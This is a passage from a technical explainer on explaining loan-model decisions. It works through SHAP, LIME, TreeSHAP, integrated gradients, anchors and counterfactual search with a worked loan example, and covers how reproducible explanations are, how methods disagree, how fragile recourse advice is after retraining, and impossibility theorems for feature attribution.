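KernelSHAP, the black-box version of SHAP, estimates all the Shapley values at once by fitting a linear formula to the scores of a sample of combinations. In the formula, each feature is 1 if it has the applicant's value and 0 if it is absent, and the coefficients are the attributions. The fit gives a combination with s of the M features present this weight:

(M − 1) / [ C(M, s) × s × (M − s) ]

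C(M, s) is the number of combinations of that size. The weight is infinite when all features are present or all are absent, so the formula must match the applicant's score and the reference score exactly. For the loan, the two coefficients must therefore add up to −50. The other two combinations would give −40 for income alone and −30 for the payment record alone, which add up to −70. The closest fit adds 10 to each, giving −30 and −20, which are the exact Shapley values.

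With more features, the explainer must choose which combinations to try. *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains that KernelSHAP is exact if it uses every combination, and otherwise concentrates on those with the most weight, since most contribute little. TrustyAI's house-price model has eight features and therefore 256 combinations, including the two fixed ones. Of the other 254, the 72 with one, two, six or seven features present carry about 70% of the weight. The tutorial's 75 samples could cover those 72 and only three of the remaining 182. If the explainer picks combinations at random, a second run can return different numbers.

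Most models need a value for every input, so the explainer fills in absent features with values from the background data and averages the model's scores.

### LIME

LIME also fits a linear formula to altered versions of the request, but gives more weight to versions that resemble the original. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, define the explanation as the simple model g that minimises

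Σ π(z) × [ f(z) − g(z) ]² + Ω(g)

where f is the deployed model, z is an altered request and Ω is a penalty for complexity. The weight is π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original request and σ sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. The procedure has five steps:

1. Create altered versions of the request.
2. Obtain the model's score for each.
3. Weight each version by its closeness to the original.
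4. Select a small number of features, so that a person can read the result.
5. Fit a linear formula in those features to the weighted scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 altered versions, the same number as IBM's system, and explained a prediction from a model of 1,000 decision trees in less than three seconds on a laptop.

For the loan model, let D² be the number of changed features and use all four possible applicants. Each coefficient is the number of points LIME expects the applicant to gain by meeting that condition:

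| Width σ | Income | Payment record | Fitted score for the applicant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal weights | 30.0 | 20.0 | 35.0 |
| 2 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 36.2 |
| 1 | 25.4 | 15.4 | 38.6 |
| 0.5 | 20.4 | 10.4 | 40.0 |

As the weighting concentrates on the applicant, the coefficients approach 20 and 10, the effects of changing each feature alone. With equal weights, the applicant who meets both conditions counts as much as the others, so LIME spreads the bonus over both coefficients.

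A narrow weighting predicts single changes well, but it predicts 70 points if the applicant meets both conditions, when the model gives 90. Equal weighting predicts 85 for that change, but it gets the applicant's own score wrong by five points and predicts 65 instead of 60 for a stable income alone.

LIME has no rule for choosing the width. Lundberg and Lee criticised its weights as heuristic and noted that its numbers may not add up to the prediction, as the last column of the table shows. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) treats LIME and KernelSHAP as two cases of the same procedure, fitting a simple model to altered inputs. KernelSHAP's weights depend only on how many features are present, so the user has no width to choose but must still choose the background data.

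### How to fill in an absent feature

An explainer can fill in absent features in two main ways. The marginal, or interventional, approach draws their values independently of the features that are present. The conditional, or observational, approach draws their values from the distribution given the features that are present.

Suppose the explainer keeps the refused applicant's lack of a stable income and has to fill in a payment record. Independent filling draws from all 100 past applicants, 70 of whom had a clean record, and gives an average score of 47. Conditional filling draws only from the 20 without a stable income, half of whom had a clean record, and gives 45. The attributions hardly differ, at −22 and −13 for independent filling and −21.7 and −13.3 for conditional filling. The methods can differ much more when two features are strongly correlated.

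Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used an extreme case to argue for independent filling. A loan version of their case includes only applicants with a missed payment, who score 40 or 60 depending on income. Half of them have a stable income. The model also receives a postcode but ignores it. All the applicants with a stable income live in one postcode, and all the others live in another.

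The average score is 50, so the explanation has to account for the refused applicant scoring 10 points lower. With independent filling, income gets −10 and the postcode gets 0. With conditional filling, the postcode alone is enough to infer the applicant's income, which lowers the expected score to 40. Whichever feature comes first therefore gets −10 and the other gets 0, and averaging over the two orders gives each −5. The applicant would be told that the postcode was half the reason for the low score, although changing the postcode could not affect the score.

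This doesn't break the condition that an unused feature gets zero, because the condition applies to v, and under conditional filling v depends on the postcode. Janzing and colleagues argued that this is the wrong v. They said that an explanation of a program should treat the values entered into it as the causes of its output, however income and postcode are related in the world. An explainer can enter one value without changing another, and independent filling describes the result.

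Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional filling and used independent filling only as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues argued that SHAP should instead be defined with independent filling. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (Rozenfeld, 2024), written at the US bank Capital One, shows that for two correlated features, the conditional values equal the average of the values from two causal models, one for each direction of influence between the features. Rozenfeld concluded that the conditional approach treats correlation as causation and that nobody should use it for correlated features.

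Independent filling has a different problem. It can create impossible people, such as Rozenfeld's example of someone under 16 with a driving licence. A credit model might receive a 19-year-old with 20 years of borrowing history. The model never learned from such cases, so its scores for them are arbitrary, and those scores affect the attributions. Rozenfeld regards this as a practical difficulty that better data or better extrapolation could reduce.

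*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the right choice depends on the question. Independent filling is "true to the model" and suits someone who wants to know how a particular model reached its score, while conditional filling is "true to the data" and suits someone using a model to learn about the world.

To test the first case, they trained a model on loans from the lending site LendingClub and ranked each applicant's features by both kinds of Shapley value. They then set up to ten features to their averages, in order of rank. Following the ranking from independent filling reduced the predicted risk of default much more. To test the second case, they took measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. Conditional filling found more of the 40, because it shared credit among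 related genes when the model had used only one of them.

The loan test was almost certain to favour independent filling. For a linear model, independent filling's attribution for a feature is exactly the change produced by setting that feature to its average, so the experiment measured nearly the same quantity it used for the ranking. The test does confirm that crediting unused features does not help change a score. The gene result also depends on the model. When Chen and colleagues used a type of model that spreads weight over related genes, independent filling also divided the credit among them.

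Independent filling is the better default for the refused applicant, who wants to know why this model gave this score. Conditional filling can still help a regulator who suspects that the model has found a substitute for a forbidden feature. Chen and colleagues tested a model that predicted death within five years and found that conditional filling gave credit to body mass index, which the model did not use but which correlates with features it did use. They noted that a simple check of the correlations can also reveal such substitutes.

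### TreeSHAP

Many credit models combine hundreds of decision trees. TreeSHAP, a white-box method from Lundberg and colleagues, uses the structure of the trees to avoid trying all 2^M combinations of present and absent features. At each split, the method follows the branch that matches the applicant's value if the feature is present. If the feature is absent, it follows both branches and weights their results by the share of training cases that went each way.

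Doing this separately for every combination would still take too long. TreeSHAP goes through each tree once and records what proportion of the combinations would reach each branch. It keeps a separate tally for each size of combination because Shapley's formula weights the sizes differently, then adds up the results for all the trees. For M features and T trees with up to L leaves and a depth of D, the work grows with T × L × D² instead of T × L × 2^M. Lundberg and colleagues could explain a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 features, in 0.08 seconds. TreeSHAP doesn't use sampling, so a second run on the same model gives the same numbers.

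However, this way of handling absent features mixes the two kinds of filling. Suppose the 100 past applicants are the training data and the loan model is a tree that asks about income first. If income is absent, the tree uses its share among all applicants, whatever the payment record, as independent filling would. If the payment record is absent, the tree uses its share among applicants without a stable income, as conditional filling would. A tree that asks the questions in the opposite order reverses this and gives different attributions, although it gives every applicant the same score:

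| Treatment of absent features | Income | Payment record |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent filling | −22.0 | −13.0 |
| Conditional filling | −21.7 | −13.3 |
| TreeSHAP, tree asks about income first | −23.0 | −12.0 |
| TreeSHAP, tree asks about payments first | −20.7 | −14.3 |

Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026) acknowledge this inconsistency in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* but report that this version, known as path-dependent, is the most widely used because it is fast. Their faster way of calculating the same values has replaced the older code in XGBoost, a popular program for building such models. The alternative compares the applicant with explicit background data and uses independent filling. According to Laberge and Pequignot, the SHAP software uses it by default when the user supplies background data. Two employees using the same software could therefore get different numbers for the same application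 if only one of them supplied background data.

The path-dependent version is more practical for explaining an old prediction because the tree stores the training counts this version needs. A lender that has kept the March model has therefore also kept the reference population. With the other version, the lender must store the background data separately.

### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients is a white-box method for neural networks and other models whose output changes smoothly. A feature's gradient, the rate at which the score changes as the feature changes, can mislead on its own. If the score stops rising once income reaches £60,000, the gradient for someone who earns £80,000 is zero, even though income raised that person's score.

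Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input x′ to the actual input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

F is the model, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. The attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for those two inputs. A program approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line between them, and 20 to 300 points are enough to come within 5% of the integral, according to *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019).

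If the loan formula accepted values between 0 and 1, a and b would fall together along the line from the applicant who scored 90 to the refused applicant. The gradient for income is 20 + 20b, which averages 30 along the line, and the gradient for the payment record is 10 + 20a, which averages 20. The attributions are −30 and −20, the same as the Shapley values.

The two methods give different answers for some other models. Sundararajan and colleagues describe a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of 0 and 0 and actual values of 1 and 3. Along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values, the first input is always the smaller, so it gets all the credit. Shapley's rule changes one input at a time, and the output rises only when the second change is made. Each input is changed second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan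 and colleagues thought it "somewhat subjective" to prefer either answer.

They also argued that integrated gradients was the only method of its kind to meet their conditions. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original claims, and proves that the method is unique under other sets of conditions. Each of these proofs justifies the method only to someone who accepts its conditions.

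Choosing a baseline is harder for loans than for pictures, where a black image is commonly used. An applicant with zeros for every feature would have no income and no debts, so it would not be a neutral baseline. The method also does not work on decision trees, because their scores change in jumps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere.

### Anchors

An anchor, the kind of rule in KServe's income example, keeps the prediction nearly fixed. In symbols, a rule A is an anchor if

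P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A ) ≥ τ

where f(x) is the decision for the applicant, z is an altered case and τ is a threshold such as 95%. The probability on the left is the rule's precision, and the share of cases to which the rule applies is its coverage. The explainer starts with an empty rule and adds conditions, testing each candidate rule on a sample of altered cases, until the precision is high enough. Among the rules that qualify, it prefers one with wide coverage.

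For the refused applicant, "no stable income" is an anchor with 100% precision, since both scores without a stable income are below 60. It covers 20 of the 100 past applicants. "Missed a payment" is not an anchor, because the model approves people who have missed a payment if they have a stable income. The payment record is therefore not in the anchor, although its Shapley value was −20 against the reference applicant who scored 90.

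Klaise and colleagues note that anchors also depend on background values. The lender refused ten of the 30 past applicants who had missed a payment, so the rule "missed a payment" has a precision of 33%. If the explainer instead draws income independently from all 100 applicants, only 20% of the altered cases lack a stable income, and the precision falls to 20%. Neither figure is near the threshold, but for a rule close to it, the way the explainer creates altered cases could determine whether the rule counts as an anchor.

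### Counterfactual search

To find a counterfactual, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, look for an altered input x′ that minimises

λ × [ f(x′) − y′ ]² + d(x, x′)

Here y′ is the desired score, d is the distance from the original input x, and λ sets the weight of the first part. The search starts from random values, finds the best x′, then increases λ and repeats until the score is close enough to y′. Different starting points can lead to different answers, which the lender can offer as alternatives.

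With a target of 60, the loan model has one smallest change, which is a stable income. Changing both features also gets the loan but requires more, and changing only the payment record fails. With real features, the answer depends on how the lender measures distance, because a pound of income and a missed payment have no common unit. Wachter and colleagues suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

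where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much the feature usually varies. A change of a given size then counts for less in a feature that varies widely. Adding up absolute differences, rather than squared ones, also favours answers that change only a few features. Yes-or-no features need a different scale, because the deviation is zero whenever more than half of the people have the same value.

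Wachter and colleagues' test on law students shows how much the choice of distance affects the results. A small neural network predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, and the search looked for changes that would have given each student an average prediction. With ordinary squared distance, it returned values for race such as 0.3, although the only valid codes were 0 and 1. After they restricted race to those codes, the search changed one student's earlier grade average from 2.7 to 8.4 and another's from 3.7 to −1.6. With the distance they recommend, the search left the grade averages the same and changed only exam scores and, for some students, race.

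The search changes each feature as if it were independent of the others. Wachter and colleagues accepted this limitation, arguing that the approach suits someone checking a file for mistakes, since an error in one entry need not affect the rest. The approach is less suitable for planning a change, because a new job might alter both income and length of employment.

Their procedure needs slightly more access to the model than the paper's title implies. They ran the search with an optimiser that follows the model's gradients. A lender with only an endpoint can't read those gradients, so it has to use another search method, which may miss the smallest change.

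In the final version of the law-school test, the counterfactuals for both black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the model used race. The counterfactuals for the three white students changed only their exam scores, even though the same model had scored these students. Wachter and colleagues therefore warn that a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged is no evidence that the feature was irrelevant.

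## Repeated runs: when the same request gets a different explanation

The calculations for the two-condition loan model give the same numbers every time because nothing in them is random or missing. A real replay may give different numbers, either because the lender has changed something since March or because the explainer samples at random.

### What has to match

The March score came from the model, the feature values and the preprocessing code, which turns an application form into the model's inputs. A replay has to use all of these as they were in March. The explainer has its own background data, settings and random seed (a number that fixes a program's random choices). If the lender ran no explainer in March, there is no original explanation to reproduce. The employee should still record the explainer's background data, settings and seed, so that a colleague who repeats the replay gets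 the same explanation.

| What has to match | What goes wrong if it differs | What the lender can record |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The explanation describes another model | The version number and a hash, a short code computed from the model file |
| Preprocessing code | The same form produces different inputs | The code's version, and the inputs after conversion |
| Feature values | Later facts about the applicant replace the earlier ones | The values themselves, rather than a customer number for looking them up |
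| Background data | The explainer compares the applicant with other people | The rows it used |
| Explainer settings | Another method, sample size or LIME width gives other numbers | The full configuration and the software version |
| Random seed | The explainer tries different altered inputs | The seed, stored with the explanation |

Suppose the lender logs only a customer number and looks up the applicant's income again in September. If the applicant found a stable job in June, the March model now returns 60 and appears to have approved the loan. The employee could at least tell from the wrong score that something had changed.

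A change in preprocessing can be harder to notice. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a model on US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. Without changing the model, Patel then gave it new cases in which each person's age was replaced with the midpoint of an age band, using three, five or ten bands. With three bands of equal width, everyone under about 41 was assigned an age of 29.2. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for only 0.8% to 5.8% of the 120 people tested. For 45% to 94% of the 120, the class stayed the same but age's SHAP value changed by more than it normally would from rerunning the explainer.

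The order of the features hardly changed in Patel's test, and the top three were typically the same. A lender that tells applicants only their main reasons might therefore have sent the same letters, but one that reports amounts would have sent different ones. Individual cases can still change a lot. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) describes a 22-year-old whose age had a noticeable SHAP value that became negligible when the software put the age into a range.

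Existing tools record some of these items. shap-monitor, an open-source program in early development, stores SHAP values for live predictions together with a model version. Its introductory example has no setting for storing the background data or a seed, and it stores explanations for only 10% of predictions. Patel's experiment shows that fuller records are feasible. It hashed every split and value in the model's trees to confirm that the model had not changed, and it derived each seed from the case and the run so that anyone could recreate a single explanation.

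### A retrained model that returns the same score

Suppose the lender retrained its loan model in June and the formula became:

score = 40 + 10a + 20b + 20ab

As before, a is 1 for a stable income, b is 1 for a clean payment record, and the lender approves applications that score 60 or more.

| Applicant | March model | June model |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 40, refused | 40, refused |
| Stable income only | 60, approved | 50, refused |
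| Clean payment record only | 50, refused | 60, approved |
| Both conditions | 90, approved | 90, approved |

The refused applicant meets neither condition. If the employee sends the March request to the June model by mistake, the score is 40, the same as in the log. But the attributions, measured against someone who meets both conditions, are −20 for income and −30 for the payment record, whereas the March model gave −30 and −20. Both pairs add up to −50, so checking the total would not reveal the mistake either. The counterfactual is also wrong. In March, a stable income alone would have secured the loan and a clean payment record alone would not, but the June model gives the opposite result.

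Reproducing the logged score is therefore a necessary but insufficient check. (It also assumes that the model gives the same output each time, and language models often don't.) In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) make the same point about their experiments, where two runs can agree on the original case while the models behave differently on the altered inputs. Some of their runs disagreed even on the original case. When they added up the attributions from separate runs on one neural network, the implied predictions differed by as much as 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1, so they did not blame the background data alone for differences between those runs.

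Replaying other requests from March makes the check stronger. Of the 100 past applicants in the loan example, 30 meet exactly one condition, and the June model gives each of them a different score than they got in March. If the lender stored a hash in March, comparing hashes is simpler and settles the question.

### Different answers from the same explainer

LIME creates its altered requests at random, so two runs fit their formulas to different data. *S-LIME* (2021) reran it on one case from a breast cancer dataset and found that even the top three features changed order. According to *BayLIME* (2020), the best way to speed LIME up is to query the model less, which makes its results less consistent between runs. In Patel's experiment, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between runs than KernelSHAP, despite using 5,000 altered requests.

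*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (2020) proposes two scores from 0 to 100 and applies them to credit-risk data. One measures whether repeated runs select the same features, and the other measures whether they give those features similar coefficients. Geada and colleagues used these scores to test TrustyAI's version of LIME. A high score shows only that the runs agree, and all of them may still describe the model badly.

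KernelSHAP can draw both its feature combinations and its background rows at random. Hwang and colleagues measured the effect on four datasets and five types of model. They explained each person five times with the same trained model, drawing 100 new background rows each time, and compared every pair of runs. The disagreement was greatest for a neural network called FT-Transformer:

| Dataset | People tested | Pairs of runs with a different top feature | Pairs with a different top three |
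|---|---:|---:|---:|
| German Credit | 198 | 4.4% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 79 | 5.9% | 30% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 9,000 | 42.9% | 49% |

On Give Me Some Credit, a large set of borrower records, about two-thirds of people got at least two different top features across five runs. The explainer evaluated all 1,024 combinations of the ten features, so this disagreement almost certainly came from the background rows.

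The attributions themselves changed much less than these percentages suggest. The overall distance between two runs' attributions almost never exceeded the researchers' threshold. Many features had similar attributions, so a small shift was enough to reorder them. Whether the reordering matters depends on how the lender uses the result. An analyst looking at a chart would see two similar sets of bars, but a letter that gives only the main reason would give a different reason.

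An explanation can vary between runs even when the model's prediction is confident. One German Credit applicant had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk. The top three reasons were credit amount, existing credits and loan duration in one run, but savings, current account status and credit history in another. The number of existing credits ranked from second to eleventh across runs. This case was extreme; for the typical applicant in that dataset, three features were in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

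#### Larger samples and exact calculation

Repeated explanations agreed more often when they used more background rows. On Give Me Some Credit, the share of pairs with a different top three fell from 49% with 100 rows to 19% with 1,600. TrustyAI's default is about 20 rows, so its users may see more disagreement than the researchers did. Explaining all 9,000 people with 100 rows took about 24 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds each. If the time grows in proportion to the number of rows, an explanation with 1,600 would take under three minutes, which is manageable for a single complaint.

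On the Diabetes data, which has eight features, the explainer could use all 313 training cases and every combination of features, and the disagreement fell to almost zero. German Credit has 16 features, and the explainer tried 1,024 of the 65,536 possible combinations. Even with the entire training set as background, the top three features differed in about 9% to 13% of pairs for the neural networks. On a medical dataset with 278 features, they differed in about 80% of pairs. A lender whose model has many features needs to increase both the background sample and the number of combinations tried.

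Better sampling can reduce the error without more queries. *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (2024) changes how KernelSHAP picks combinations. The method first picks a size, with every size equally likely, and then a random combination of that size. This halved the error on average, but it doesn't help with an unrepresentative background. For that problem, Hwang and colleagues tested "compress then explain", which selects rows to resemble the whole training set. On Give Me Some Credit, it lowered the share of pairs with a different top feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. For LIME, *S-LIME* keeps adding altered requests until a statistical test indicates that the selection of features is stable.

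For some models, such as decision trees, TreeSHAP can calculate SHAP values exactly. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) notes that SHAP is also deterministic for logistic regression, while LIME's explanations of the same model still vary between runs. For a lender using one of these types of model, an exact method is the simplest way to get the same explanation each time.

#### Fixed seeds and repeated runs

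Fixing the seed makes a replay repeatable but not more accurate. If five seeds give five different top features, storing one seed preserves only one of those answers. A lender could also try several seeds and keep the explanation it liked best, so it is safer to derive the seed from the request's identifier by a fixed rule. A fixed seed may still leave some randomness, as Hwang and colleagues found when KernelSHAP tried only some of the feature combinations.

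They recommend running the explainer several times and reporting the spread. Their sample report gives each feature's median attribution, its range, its highest and lowest rank, and how often it was in the top three. Features that reach the top three in at least four of five runs form a "stable core". For the applicant with the 94% risk, no feature qualified, and an employee who saw this would know not to name a single main reason. The four-in-five rule is only an illustration, and no one has tested whether it leads to better decisions. The report also doesn't show errors that all five runs share, such as those caused by an unsuitable background.

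### Which people the explainer compares the applicant with

Summarising the background with K-means, which groups similar people and replaces each group with one representative, makes repeated runs agree closely, but on a different explanation from the one the whole training set gives. Hwang and colleagues measured this difference for a decision tree trained on Give Me Some Credit. The top three differed from those obtained with the whole training set in 89% of comparisons when they used K-means, against 6% when they used randomly chosen rows. They point out that this is not strictly an error, because a summarised background defines a different question. A lender that wants to compare the applicant with its actual past applicants would still be better off with random rows, although the explanations vary more between runs.

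The choice of comparison group can matter even when the sample is large. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) simulated credit refusals and compared each refused applicant first with people in a particular score band and then with people who resembled the applicant. For 11% of applicants, the switch changed the main reason from missed payments to revolving credit, such as card balances, and for 5% it did the reverse. Among the 11%, the similar people had missed more payments than those in the score band, so the applicant's missed payments stood out less.

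The lender has to decide which group to compare a refused applicant with, because taking more samples cannot show which group is right. It should preferably decide before anyone complains, and it has to apply the same rule to everyone.

### Different methods

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) is an early study of disagreement between explanation methods. It reports interviews with 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had seen methods give conflicting explanations of the same prediction. The interviewees cared whether the methods chose the same top features, ranked them in the same order and gave each the same direction of effect. They paid little attention to the exact numbers, since LIME and SHAP use different scales.

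The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient-based methods. They used enough samples for the results to stabilize, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain much of what they found. For a neural network trained on criminal defendants' records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders for at least some defendants. Disagreement was stronger on German Credit, perhaps because it has 20 features instead of seven. It was at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression. Some methods usually agreed, such as integrated gradients and a simpler method that multiplies each gradient by the input value.

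*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports a similar result for credit data. Over the whole dataset, SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features but ranked them differently. LIME's top feature, owning a home outright, was eleventh under SHAP. The paper advises against averaging the two rankings, because the average depends on the common scale chosen and represents neither method.

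For the March loan model, LIME with a narrow weighting and Shapley's rule gave different numbers for income because they measure different things. Their disagreement does not prove that either method is wrong. An employee who knows what the applicant is asking can choose between them.

In practice, people often have no such reason for their choice. Krishna and colleagues showed pairs of conflicting explanations to about two dozen researchers and practitioners. In 86% of the responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know how to choose. Fixing the method in advance prevents a lender from running several and then picking, even unintentionally, the one that gives the most convenient reasons.

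*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that different explainers give similar explanations of it, with an adjustable weight on agreement. This can't help with a prediction that an older model has already made. The explanations may also agree more without being more accurate.

### After retraining

Retraining a model on the same data can change an explanation, because many training procedures start from random values. Hwang and colleagues compared the effect of retraining with that of rerunning the explainer. Retraining generally changed the explanations more on the two small datasets, while rerunning the explainer changed them more on the two large ones. A lender with plenty of data may therefore gain more from a larger background dataset than from a more stable training procedure.

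Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 models on the records of 30,000 credit card customers in Taiwan, changing only the seed. The models were almost equally accurate. The most and least important features kept their ranks, while those in the middle moved up and down. These rankings are based on averages across all customers, and rankings for one person may well be less stable.

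Keeping the March model, as Han did, solves this problem for anyone who wants to know why the lender refused the loan in March. It doesn't help an applicant who follows the lender's advice and applies again, because the new model will score the new application. *Setting the Right Expectations* (2023) reports that the researchers Ferrario and Loi call this an "Unfortunate Counterfactual Event".

#### How often the advice fails

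In *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*, Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju (2020) trained models on one version of a dataset, found counterfactuals for the people those models rejected, and tested the counterfactuals on models trained on a later or different version. For German Credit, the second version corrected errors in the first. With the search method of Wachter and colleagues, the update invalidated 37% of the counterfactuals for a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees), 24% for another kind of tree model and 4% for logistic regression. On bail records from 1978 and 1980, 98% failed for logistic regression and less than 1% for both tree models. Because the failure rate varies this much with the dataset and the model, no single rate applies to every lender.

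They also explained why cheap advice is fragile. A search for the smallest change stops just past the cut-off, where a slight movement of the cut-off is enough to undo it. For a linear model whose boundary between refusal and approval shifts by a distance δ against the applicant, they derived this share of failures:

1 − e^(−ρδ)

Here 1/ρ is the average distance by which the advice overshoots the old boundary. If the boundary moves by that distance, about 63% of the advice fails. The formula assumes that the search is equally likely to stop at every step. Real searches may not meet this assumption, but the general point doesn't depend on it.

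Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) ran the broadest recent test in *Robust to Which Model Change?*. They trained small neural networks on four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network. Some versions started training from new random values, and others used altered data, different training settings or a different design. Advice from the ordinary Wachter search still worked for 52% to 68% of people, depending on the dataset. Yet retraining on a resampled version of the data changed only about 5% of the networks' predictions. Advice is much more fragile than ordinary predictions because the search is designed to place people near the cut-off.

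#### Advice designed to survive an update

Several methods search for counterfactuals that will still work after the model changes. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduced an early one, ROAR, whose counterfactuals are designed to withstand the most harmful model change within a set range. The table gives Kostrzewa and Zięba's results for HELOC, a dataset about home-equity credit. The last column shows the average change per feature, relative to how much that feature usually varies.

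| Method | How it prepares for a new model | Requests with advice that still worked | Size of change |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Wachter search | It makes no preparation | 52.0% | 0.435 |
| Nearest favourable case | It makes no preparation | 83.1% | 0.858 |
| ROAR with LIME | It plans for the worst change to a simple local copy of the model | 86.2% | 0.477 |
| APΔS | It tests random small changes to the model's parameters | 93.8% | 0.363 |
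| BetaRCE | It tests the advice on 32 retrained models | 97.7% | 0.920 |
| RNCE | It rules out failure for all parameter changes within a small range | 99.2% | 0.948 |
| RobX, balanced | It moves towards training cases with stable scores | 100.0% | 0.959 |
| RobX, strict | It does the same with a higher standard of stability | 100.0% | 1.367 |

The most reliable methods required two to three times as much change as the Wachter search did. The loan example has the same trade-off. "Get a stable income" is the smallest change that works in March, but it fails under the June model. Meeting both conditions gives a score of 90 under either model, so it is safe advice, but an applicant who followed it in March would have done more than necessary.

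APΔS looks like an exception because it suggested smaller changes than the Wachter search and they stayed valid far more often, but its results were uneven. On a breast cancer dataset, its advice stayed valid under 94% of the small parameter changes it was designed for, but under only 11% of the retrainings from new random values. RobX was the most robust across all the kinds of change. The experiment covered only small neural networks with numeric features, so it provides little evidence about the tree models that many lenders use.

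Newer methods let the lender choose how cautious to be. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) has one setting for how strongly a group of models must agree that the advice will work, and raising it means advising a larger change. *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for model changes up to a given size. The lender still has to predict how large the next update will be, and the breast cancer result shows what can happen when the update is of a different kind.

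Advice can fail even if the lender never changes its model. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed and simulated people whose circumstances followed a trend while they acted on the advice. The advice failed more often when the trend was stronger, even when it came from methods designed to be robust. An applicant may need months to reduce a debt-to-income ratio, and income or living costs can change in the meantime.

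An employee answering the September letter may therefore need to run two models. The March model shows that a stable income would have been enough to get the loan then. The June model shows that an applicant who reapplies now needs a clean payment record instead. If the lender advised the applicant in March to find a stable income, Rawal and colleagues would expect it to approve a new application that followed the advice. The lender can use the stored March model to check whether the applicant now meets the old standard.

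## Mathematical proofs: what an attribution cannot establish

Even if the lender has kept the March model, stored the background data and calculated the Shapley values exactly, so that every replay gives the same numbers, a reader can still draw a false conclusion from them. Since 2022, several groups have proved that particular conclusions don't follow from an attribution, however carefully someone computes it. Each proof rests on assumptions about the model and the question, so a lender has to check whether those assumptions fit its own case.

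### Whether a slightly higher income would help

Suppose an applicant earns £30,000 and the explainer attributes a 20-point drop in their score to income. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that we cannot safely conclude from this that a small raise would have improved the score.

An example with two models that use only income shows why. It compares the applicant with someone who earns £50,000. Each model's score changes linearly between the incomes in the table.

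| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| £30,000 (the applicant) | 50 | 50 |
| £33,000 | 53 | 47 |
| £35,000 | 55 | 45 |
| £50,000 (the reference) | 70 | 70 |

With a single feature, SHAP and integrated gradients both return the difference between the two scores, −20 for both models. But a £3,000 raise would add three points under model A and subtract three under model B.

The theorem extends this to models with many features, for attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output for the applicant and its average output for the background data. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP when it fills in absent features independently.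 Bilodeau and colleagues expect a similar result for conditional filling but have not proved it.

They also make two assumptions about the setting:

- The feature can vary around the applicant's value, and some of the background data lie outside the small range in question.
- The class of possible models is rich. Whatever behaviour someone imagines near the applicant, the class includes models that behave that way there and follow straight lines elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

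Now suppose someone devises a rule that looks only at the attribution and decides whether a higher income would lower the score. The rule's sensitivity is its chance of detecting a model in which it would. Its specificity is its chance of clearing a model in which a higher income would raise the score. Both figures refer to the model that the rule handles worst. The theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

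A coin toss achieves 50% on each, which already reaches this limit. The proof has four steps:

1. Choose two behaviours to tell apart, such as a score that rises with income near £30,000 and one that falls.
2. Change each model's slope outside that range. This alters its average score on the background data without affecting its behaviour near the applicant.
3. Because the method is complete and linear, the attribution depends on the gap between the applicant's score and that average. Choose the slopes so that both models get the same attribution.
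4. A rule that looks only at the attribution has to treat the two models alike, so whatever it gains on one it loses on the other.

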